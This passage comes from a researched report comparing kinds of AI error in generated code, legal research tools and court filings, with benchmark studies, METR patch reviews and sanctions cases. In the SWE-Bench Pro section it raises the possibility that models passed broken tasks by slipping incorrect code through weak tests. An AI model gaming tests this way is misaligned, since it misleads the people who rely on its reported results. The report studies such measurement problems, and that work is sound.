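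The strict rule soon became the norm. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, used APPS but dropped the average and kept strict accuracy. One argument for that choice is that the average depends on which tests someone happened to write, just as a biography's share of true claims depends on how it is split into claims. If half the tests for a yes-or-no problem have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 50% instead of 0. If a program passes 9 out of 10 tests, adding 10 more tests of a case it already handles raises its average to 19 out of 20, while its strict score stays at 0.

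Even under strict marking, a wrong program can pass if there are too few tests. Some APPS problems have only two. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 of these that GPT-Neo had passed and found that 8 of the programs, or two thirds, were wrong. They still put the false positive rate below 1%, because that rate measures how often wrong programs pass, and they divided the 8 by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved.

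### What the errors look like

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of prices. Each line below contains a different kind of error.

| Error | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | `import no_such_package` | Crashes, because there is nothing to import |
| Invented function | `statistics.average(prices)` | Crashes, because the module has `mean` but no `average` |
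| Real function misused | `statistics.mean(prices, digits=2)` | Crashes, because `mean` has no rounding option |
| Wrong logic that runs | `sum(prices) // len(prices)` | Drops the fraction, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1 |
| Missing case | `sum(prices) / len(prices)` | Works for every list except an empty one, where it crashes |
| Outdated interface | `old_prices.append(new_prices)` | Joined two series in pandas, a data library, until version 2.0 removed it |

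The invented function is closer to a substitution than a fabrication, because `average` exists in another library, NumPy. The invented function, the invented package, the misused function and the outdated call all crash as soon as anyone runs them. The version with `//` is harder to catch, because it passes every test whose answer is a whole number. The version with the missing case passes until someone tries an empty list.

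### How often each kind occurs

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied functions from real software projects, which have to work with code and files elsewhere in the project. Six models each wrote 10 versions of 230 Python functions, and annotators labelled the errors by hand.

| Type of error | Example from the study | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
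| Doesn't do what the task asked | Ignores the time zone | 36.66 |
| Misuses a function | `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, which has no `year` option | 20.41 |
| Gets files, settings or connections wrong | Looks in a folder that doesn't exist | 12.36 |
| Relies on undefined project code | Calls `generate_default_schema()` instead of `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()` | 11.26 |
| Lacks background knowledge | Creates the wrong files for a storage standard | 8.82 |
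| Breaks an unstated requirement, such as security | `yaml.load` instead of `yaml.safe_load` | 6.86 |
| Misuses a library or framework | Brings asynchronous code into an ordinary cache | 2.68 |
| Doesn't fit the installed software | Imports `_lfu_cache`, which isn't there | 0.94 |

Zhang and colleagues group outdated functions with wrong parameters and missing checks under misused functions, so the shares don't show how common outdated functions are.

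The `yaml.load` example could fit several rows. In old versions of the PyYAML package, that call could run commands hidden in a file. Since version 6, it fails unless the programmer adds a second argument, so whether the line is a security hole or an outdated interface depends on the installed version. The model's function also passes `yaml.load` a variable it never defines, `spec_content`, so the code would probably crash before either problem mattered.

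The six models were weak by current standards. The best, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, got 10.4% of the functions right on its first attempt.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition of error. The study examined 3,120 programs from five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and counted a hallucination only where the code openly contradicted the request, the surrounding code or known facts. One task defined a number sequence in which term 1 is 3. Of two programs that failed this task, one set term 1 to 1, which the study classed as a hallucination. The other set it correctly but tried to use a term it hadn't yet calculated, which the study classed as a reasoning error.

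Of the 3,120 programs, 1,962 (63%) failed their tests, but only 1,134 (36%) contained a hallucination. There were 899 programs that failed without a hallucination and 71 that passed with one. Code can pass despite a contradiction if, for example, the line containing it never affects the result. *CodeTD* (2026), a paper on detecting bad code before anyone runs it, counts all functionally incorrect code as hallucination. The same programs therefore have a hallucination rate of 63% under one published definition and 36% under another.

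The most common hallucination in Liu and colleagues' sample was code whose behaviour contradicted the request (35.4%), followed by errors about a library or project (26.0%) and undefined variables (16.9%). In DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, code that contradicted the request ranked third, and errors about libraries and projects made up a larger share of hallucinations than in any other model.

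*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) classified errors by what happened when the code ran. The four types are mapping errors (such as requesting the sixth item in a list of five), naming errors (undefined variables and invented modules), resource errors (such as running out of memory) and logic errors (wrong output, or code that starts repeating itself). The study tested 17 models on 699 problems from APPS. GPT-4's error rates were 19% for mapping, 20% for naming, 2% for resources and 58% for logic.

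These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Tian and colleagues measured each type of error only on problems that models had often failed in that way. GPT-4's overall rate of 33% also depends on the mix of error types, since 41% of the samples test for logic errors. Invented modules were rare even on the problems chosen to provoke them, and ten of the 17 models produced none. Coding puzzles seldom need outside packages, so the benchmark is a poor test for invented ones.

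### From crashes to wrong answers

Newer studies suggest that logic errors now dominate. According to *CodeTD*, they account for about 78% of the incorrect code that modern coding models write. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of server-side programming, the small model Qwen3-8B failed 76 times because of a missing file path, while GPT-5 did so only 19 times. Logic errors were more prominent among the failures of GPT-5 (30 cases) and of a much larger Qwen model (49 cases).

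Part of this shift occurs because errors surface in order. A program that won't start can't reveal a logic error, so a model that stops making early mistakes will show more of the later ones. *RoadmapBench* (2026), in which AI agents upgrade software from one version to another, sorts failures by the stage at which they occur. Bugs such as a wrong formula or a count that is off by one make up 23% of failures. It also includes categories that studies of short functions don't need, such as working code that the rest of the program can't reach, and agents that explore a project at length but never write anything.

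*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the largest recent count, covers 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that failed to compile or crashed. It excludes logic errors, where a program runs but gives the wrong output, because a compiler reports why it rejected a program, whereas a grader who sees a wrong output has to work out what the program should have done. Of the programs counted, 52,669 failed to compile, and 44% of those were in Rust, which has stricter checks. Models as capable as GPT-4.1-mini still left out variable declarations or library imports, but the study doesn't show how common these mistakes are compared with logic errors.

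Stronger models still misuse functions. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code to produce office documents. Some programs crashed because they called methods that don't exist. Others attempted the right operation but used the wrong parameter, style name or colour value. A coding agent on the same test got 98–99% of its programs to run. An agent can fix a crash after seeing the error message, but it gets no message when a heading is the wrong colour.

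### Invented packages

Programmers download packages, which are bundles of other people's code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package name that a model invents can break an otherwise correct program, and is a security risk because an attacker can register the name. In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in the two languages. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names.

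Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names against the live registries. The table's last column is a further calculation from those results that excludes prompts where the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented (%) | All answers with an invented package (%) | Usable answers with an invented package (%) |
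|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate of invented packages per mention but the best rate per answer. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those answers couldn't contain an invented package. If they are excluded, it falls to third place on the per-answer rate.

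The best of these models is no better than GPT-4 Turbo was in 2024, but the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now matches the commercial ones. Smaller open models are still far behind. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, on average across eight models, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. For a small Qwen model, the figure was 48%. When the models were given retrieved information, the average fell to 11.5%.

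Matching rules also affect these rates. A program that uses PyYAML has to import it as `yaml`, so a grader who looks for a package called "yaml" could mark correct code as wrong. Churilov's earlier versions had this kind of error and used outdated package lists. Correcting these and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the study of eight models, counting Python's built-in modules as invented would have raised the Python average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

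All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of those differed from a real package's name by one character. As with a digital object identifier, one wrong character makes the name fail.

### Passing the tests and failing review

Code can also pass every test and still need work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a set of code changes) for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

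Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. On average, approval rates were 35 percentage points below the test scores before this adjustment and still 24 points below after it.

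The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which may not matter to someone who wants a script to run once. They rejected others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to an acceptable solution, from 0 to 100%. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the results hardly changed, so missing finishing touches don't fully explain the gap.

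An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

### When the tests are wrong

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways a weak test suite can miss errors. In a coverage gap, no test runs the changed code. In a semantic blind spot, a test runs the code but accepts a result that only looks right. The paper's remedy is to write plausible wrong patches that pass, then add tests that reject them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) instead searches for inputs that make two versions of a program behave differently, which can expose a wrong patch that the original tests accepted.

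Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. An AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. The flaw the engineers flagged most often was tests too weak to catch incorrect programs, which they found in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Most of the other flaws could make a correct program fail, for example because a test demanded details that the instructions never mentioned.

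The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, solving every sound task would alone earn a model about 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken tasks, either by getting incorrect code through weak tests or by meeting unstated requirements. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

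### Working code that isn't safe

Ordinary tests rarely include hostile input. Suppose a program looks up a user with this line:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

Code that inserts a typed name directly into a database query works for a name such as Alice. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the database returns every user. Nogueira and colleagues found that models often left out basic input checks and protections against memory errors, and they consider such flaws more serious than purely functional mistakes. Tian and colleagues left security out of their error categories, while Zhang and colleagues grouped it with slow or untidy code.

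Code needs separate tests for security and for whether it works, and the useful figure is the share of programs that pass both. That share can't be worked out from two separate scores. If 70 of 100 programs work and 60 are secure, anywhere from 30 to 60 could be both. A security score alone is also easy to game, because a program that does nothing has few weaknesses to exploit.

### How far the defence of tests holds

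Tests are fast and reusable, and they don't depend on a reviewer's taste. METR's own results support them as a check on whether code does its main job. In the 2025 comparison, all 11 reviewed patches that failed the tests had a fault in their core function, as did one of the four that passed. In the 2026 study, METR had maintainers review patches that failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests rejected valid work. But OpenAI's audit shows that the tests in other benchmarks can be much less fair, so this defence of tests holds only where someone has checked them.

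Passing the tests also doesn't imply quality in areas they never measured. In the 2025 comparison, formatting problems were about as common in patches that passed (75%) as in those that failed (73%). METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually do. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

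A patch that fails its tests can still be useful, too. METR estimated that the 15 patches from 2025 would take an average of 42 minutes each to fix, and that the four that had passed would take 26. That implies about 48 minutes for each one that failed. The human programmers who did the original tasks took an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, but they suggest that repair time could measure some of the value of half-right code that a pass-or-fail mark leaves out.

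## Kinds of error in legal research and court filings

The only way to test a legal citation is to look up the case and read it. American courts follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge what the law already is. The citation has to name a real case, give the right details for finding it, quote it accurately and state its holding, which is the rule the court applied to decide the case. The case must also still be good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has undone it.

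The citation *Robers v. United States*, 572 U.S. 639 (2014), refers to a decision that starts on page 639 of volume 572 of the Supreme Court's official reports. Robers had taken part in mortgage fraud and had to repay the banks' losses. The Court held that a bank that receives the house behind a fraudulent loan has not yet recovered any of the property it lost. Each citation in the table fails one of the five requirements.

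| Requirement | A citation that fails it |
|---|---|
| The case exists | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented |
| The details lead to it | *Robers*, "527 U.S. 639", which swaps two digits and points into a 1999 patent case |
| The quotation is accurate | *Robers*, with a fair paraphrase of the holding printed in quotation marks |
| The holding is right | *Robers*, for the rule that receiving the house does count as getting property back |
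| The case is still good law | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), for a test of abortion laws that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022 |

An invented case has no correct page, wording or holding, although real cases may support the rule it is cited for. The other four citations each have one fault, so a grader who weighted the five requirements equally would score them all at 0.8, including the one that reverses the holding.

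The errors also take different amounts of work to find. A quick search shows that *Varghese* doesn't exist. A lawyer has to read *Robers* to see that its holding was stated backwards. To find out whether a case is still good law, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.

### What the first tests measured

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested general-purpose models that had no legal database to search. According to *Stanford Study Finds High Percentage of Errors Using Large Language Models*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary of the early results, they put 200,000 queries to each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. All three models are long out of date. The summary reports that they were wrong about a case's holding at least 75% of the time, and that most did no better than guessing when asked how one case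 related to another as precedent. In the study's later figures, the average hallucination rate ranged from 58% to 82% across models.

Legal publishers responded with tools that retrieve cases and statutes from the publisher's own database and have a model write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such promises in the spring of 2024 on three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It also tested GPT-4, without a database, for comparison.

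Their 202 questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers
- 70 questions where the answer depends on the place or date, such as those on which appeal courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion

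The team registered the questions publicly before running the study, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded every answer themselves.

### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal and, if it was correct, whether its citations supported it. They considered a simple split between hallucinated and not hallucinated too coarse for tools that cite sources.

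Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right, is correct and grounded. An answer that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. An answer that says yes and cites nothing is correct but ungrounded.

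They then combined the labels into three results. An answer was accurate if it was correct and grounded, hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. Answers without citations counted as incomplete because they contain no false claim about a source.

Under these rules, an answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct, but one false statement made the whole answer incorrect. The hallucination rate is therefore the share of responses that contain an error, and it is lenient about omissions. It also combines two faults that a lawyer would fix differently, since a correct rule with the wrong case attached needs a new citation and a false rule needs new research.

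| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 | 175 |

(The fifth column is a further calculation from the other three percentages. The paper's own figures vary by a point or so from place to place.)

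Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it often gave no complete answer. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool did worse than Lexis+ AI partly because longer answers contain more statements that can be false. By a rough calculation, if errors were independent and Lexis+ AI had written 350 words instead of 219 at the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%. Length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

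To test the labels, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and gave 41 of them (85.4%) the same final result. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77. That is good for questions this difficult, though 48 answers is a small sample. Both figures measure agreement on the three possible final results, so they don't show how well graders could tell a false statement from a misgrounded one.

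Some of those judgements are close. Magesh and colleagues marked citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, but an overruled case can still give a lawyer a useful start, and they accept that groundedness may be a matter of degree.

### Real cases, wrong law

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the opposite of its holding (see the table above). It credited a court with recognising players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

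An AI answer can cite a real case and still be wrong. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a Judge Brinkema. Its description implied that a third judge had written the decision. The citation was still hallucination-free by LexisNexis's standard because it led to a real document.

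A citator can miss this kind of error too. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the abandoned test from *Casey* but cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that describes the test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so the tool displayed it with a positive symbol. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software filtered out citations that carried a warning flag. Readers then had no citation to check for the statements most likely to be false.

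The tools also went wrong at different stages. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, and allowed an answer to have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw's tool, which often retrieved the right case but misinterpreted it. The researchers had to infer these causes, because neither company shows which passages its model received.

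### The argument over which product was tested

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The only Thomson Reuters tool it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and checklists instead of case law. According to LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, critics said that tool wasn't comparable to Lexis+ AI. One of them, the law firm librarian and blogger Greg Lambert, asked Westlaw's tool a question that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong, about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. He got the correct answer, that she hadn't dissented.

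Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw product, and that this secrecy was part of the problem the study described. Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters wrote that the company gave access in the days before publication, but according to the paper, access came after the first results were out. Colbert was confident that a follow-up would be positive.

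In the retest, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice the rate of the product that critics had called an unfair stand-in. The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but it had made Thomson Reuters look better on this measure.

LexisNexis objected on other grounds, telling LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the study used a broader definition of hallucination, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had fixed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues also say that their questions were deliberately hard and that the results don't estimate how often lawyers run into errors in daily work. The study does refute the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

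### Evidence on newer tools

Those rates describe products from early 2024. LLRX (2026), a legal research site, warned in April that the study's last update "may be light-years ago" in AI terms. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three other legal tools, including Alexi, with general-purpose AI and with lawyers. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reports that both kinds of AI matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* says that Krishnan, one of the people behind the test, still wanted human input on the roughly 30% of answers that a tool with 70% accuracy would get wrong.

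Vals AI's accuracy scores and the Stanford hallucination rates come from different questions and marking schemes, so comparing them doesn't show how much legal tools have improved. Neither gives a current figure for Lexis or Westlaw.

Court records show that the problem persists. Vaquill, a legal data company, describes an April 2026 decision, *Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted legal publishers carry a risk of errors.

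### A database of errors that courts caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public record of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material and discussed it in more than a passing remark. A few entries involve AI use that nobody confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgement call.

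The database sorts errors by what went wrong (fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented) and by the kind of material, such as case law or exhibits. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited *Varghese*, lists 10 items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the fabrications after the other side challenged them.

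Even these counts depend on how someone divides the errors. Charlotin's summary of *Mata* mentions at least six invented decisions "complete with fabricated quotes", yet the tally includes only one false quotation. A quotation from a case that doesn't exist could count as part of the fabrication or as a separate error.

The database listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. Vaquill downloaded the October version and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. For most of them, nobody recorded which AI tool had produced the error.

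These figures don't show how often AI gets the law wrong. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Invented cases are easier to notice, because an opponent who searches for one finds nothing. A misdescribed case may go unnoticed unless someone reads it. Even then, a judge may put the mistake down to ordinary overstatement, since lawyers also misdescribed cases before chatbots existed.

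Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 100 filings cite an invented case and another 100 misread a real one, and that courts catch 60 of the first group and 5 of the second. Invented cases would then make up 92% of the recorded errors, even though the two errors were equally common.

Studies that check every citation find a very different mix of errors. In Jeong's tests of biomedical research agents, misgrounded citations outnumbered nonexistent papers by at least 14 to one. Law may differ from medicine, but the contrast is a strong reason not to assume that AI errors in general occur in the same proportions as those in the database.

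The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. According to a November 2026 news item listed by Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), research by Ho found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. The rise in recorded errors could therefore come from wider use, closer checking or both, even if the tools are improving.

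### The Concord citation

The clearest half-right citation in a court filing comes from a lawsuit over song lyrics that Concord and other music publishers brought against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In spring 2025 the two sides were arguing over how large a sample of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, filed a sworn declaration that proposed a 25% margin of error and cited a statistics article in support.

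Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces a footnote citation to "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, in volume 78 of *The American Statistician*, 2024. No such article exists. The footnote's link leads to "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The citation gave the correct journal, volume, pages, year and link for that article.

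Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explained how this happened. A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, found the real article through Google. Dukanovic, another lawyer there, then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The team's manual check corrected the volume and page numbers but missed the errors in the title and authors. It also missed smaller mistakes in two other citations, one of which gave "Windward Environmental LLC" as "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

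The filed citation gets five of seven fields right, for a score of 0.71. Claude's version would score only 0.43 if the volume and pages were both wrong or missing before the lawyers intervened. On the four fields used for the NeurIPS references, the filed version scores 0.50, the same as the Paolone reference, which has an invented title and no link. The filed version scores 0 under exact match, under the title rule and under any check limited to titles and authors. Yet despite the false title, a reader could open the right article with one click because the link works.

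The article recommends a relative margin of error between 10% and 50%, and Dukanovic called Chen's figure of 25% entirely consistent with that. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) replied that a range isn't a settled standard, and pointed out that Anthropic had told the court that 25% was "widely accepted". The article supports 25% as a reasonable choice but doesn't show that it is the accepted one, so the citation was arguably half-right in substance as well as in form.

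In her order of 23 May 2025, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert’s Declaration*, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the false title and authors "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She found the error serious, though "not quite so grave as it at first appeared", because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found the source. She doubted that a proper manual check could have missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, which she took into account when deciding the sample size. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025) reports that she ordered a sample of 5 million records. The publishers had wanted 25 million and Anthropic 1 million.

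### How courts respond to different errors

Judges often list the types of error separately. In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers in November 2025 to explain two cases that didn't appear to exist, quotations that weren't in the cases cited, and misstated holdings, according to Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge*. A month later, the judge in a patent case against Overstock drew nearly the same distinctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). In both cases the lawyers had to answer for all the errors together.

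No type of error carries a fixed penalty. The table draws on the Concord filings, Vaquill's account of *Couvrette* and, for the most recent case, NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

| Case | Error | Court's response |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota, January 2025 | An expert cited two invented articles and gave a third the wrong authors | Excluded the expert's whole declaration |
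| *Concord v. Anthropic*, California, May 2025 | A real, linked article had the wrong title and authors | Struck one paragraph |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | A filing cited invented cases, and a "correction" deleted them but kept the legal claims | $110,204.38 in penalties and fees |
| *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, Washington, July and August 2026 | A lawyer made dozens of false factual and legal citations, and an expert cited invented articles | Sanctioned the lawyer and excluded the expert |

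*Kohls* and *Concord* are the most similar of these cases, and the publishers cited *Kohls* when they asked the court to throw out Chen's entire declaration. The *Kohls* court held that fake citations in a sworn statement destroyed the expert's credibility even if the mistake was innocent and the expert's points were accurate. In *Concord*, Van Keulen gave weight to the fact that there was a real article behind the false details. But the expert in *Kohls* used AI in drafting the statement, while in *Concord* a lawyer used Claude to format the citation. The number of errors also differed, so the type of error alone can't explain the milder result in *Concord*.

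Under the Stanford scheme, deleting a false citation and leaving a correct statement of law would improve an answer's grade from hallucinated to incomplete. But in *Couvrette*, the Oregon court called the same kind of edit a cover-up, because it hid from the judge that the claims had come with invented support.

Courts often give more weight to a lawyer's honesty after an error is found than to the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that an early admission of AI use might have earned lesser sanctions. The size of a fine therefore doesn't reliably show how serious a court considers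 an invented case compared with a false quotation or a misread holding.

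## The case for reporting error types instead of one score

Suppose two systems each get 20 references in 100 wrong. The first writes from memory and invents 20 papers, while the second searches a database and returns the wrong paper 20 times. A search tool might fix the first system. The second already has one and needs a check that the record it found is the one requested. Their shared 20% error rate doesn't show developers which repair each system needs. Supporters of error-type reporting therefore want counts by type published first, and any single score after them.

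Rao and Callison-Burch applied this idea in their labels for BibTeX fields. They read a fabricated value as a sign that the model generated it from nothing, and a substituted value as a sign that it retrieved the wrong record. Their results also show that models with similar scores can make different errors. GPT-5 got 81.4% of fields right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 80.4%, but Claude left 13.8% of fields blank. The study's combined counts imply that GPT-5 left about 10.6% blank. That leaves wrong or incomplete values in about 8% of GPT-5's fields and 6% of Claude's.

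Some types of error were easier to fix than others. When the researchers let the two models query library databases while writing, the models fixed 49% of the blank fields and 48% of the partially correct ones, but only 18% of the fabricated values and 15% of the substituted ones. This supports counting blanks separately from wrong values. It gives less support for separating fabricated values from substituted ones, since the models fixed similarly small shares of both.

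A developer who looks only at error counts by type can choose the worse repair. Claude's most common error was leaving a field blank. It filled 42.6% of its blanks with the lookup tool, but only 32.2% when the researchers fetched the record themselves and asked it to revise a finished entry. Revision still gave the higher overall accuracy (87.2% against 84.0%), because Claude lost only 0.4% of the fields it had originally got right, against 5.3% with the lookup tool.

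### Six errors in three fields

Researchers who study AI errors in citations, code and law use different names for them, but many of the errors are alike. The table sorts examples from all three fields into six types.

| Error | Citations | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing does not exist | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", credited to Paolone and eight others | A package that no registry lists | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* |
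| A different real thing was named | Another 2016 paper by Yamashita on the same cancer | `statistics.average`, a function that belongs to NumPy | *Luther v. Locke*, offered as an opinion by a fictional judge |
| A detail is wrong | Pages 539–547 instead of 548–556 | `//` instead of `/` when taking an average | A paraphrase of *Robers* in quotation marks |
| The thing is real but does not support the use made of it | MuSR, cited correctly for a result it doesn't contain | `statistics.mean`, told to round its answer | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding |
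| Something needed is missing | A blank DOI | No provision for an empty list | A correct rule with no case behind it |
| It is out of date | A web link that used to work | `append` in pandas, which version 2.0 removed | The abortion test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022 |

None of the published schemes covers the whole table. Citation schemes are good at spotting papers that don't exist, but most don't check for misuse or age. Rao and Callison-Burch accept any published version of a paper, and a retracted paper with the right details would score full marks. Wrong details are also hard to classify. The wrong page range in the table received the label "fabricated", the same as a DOI that a model made up.

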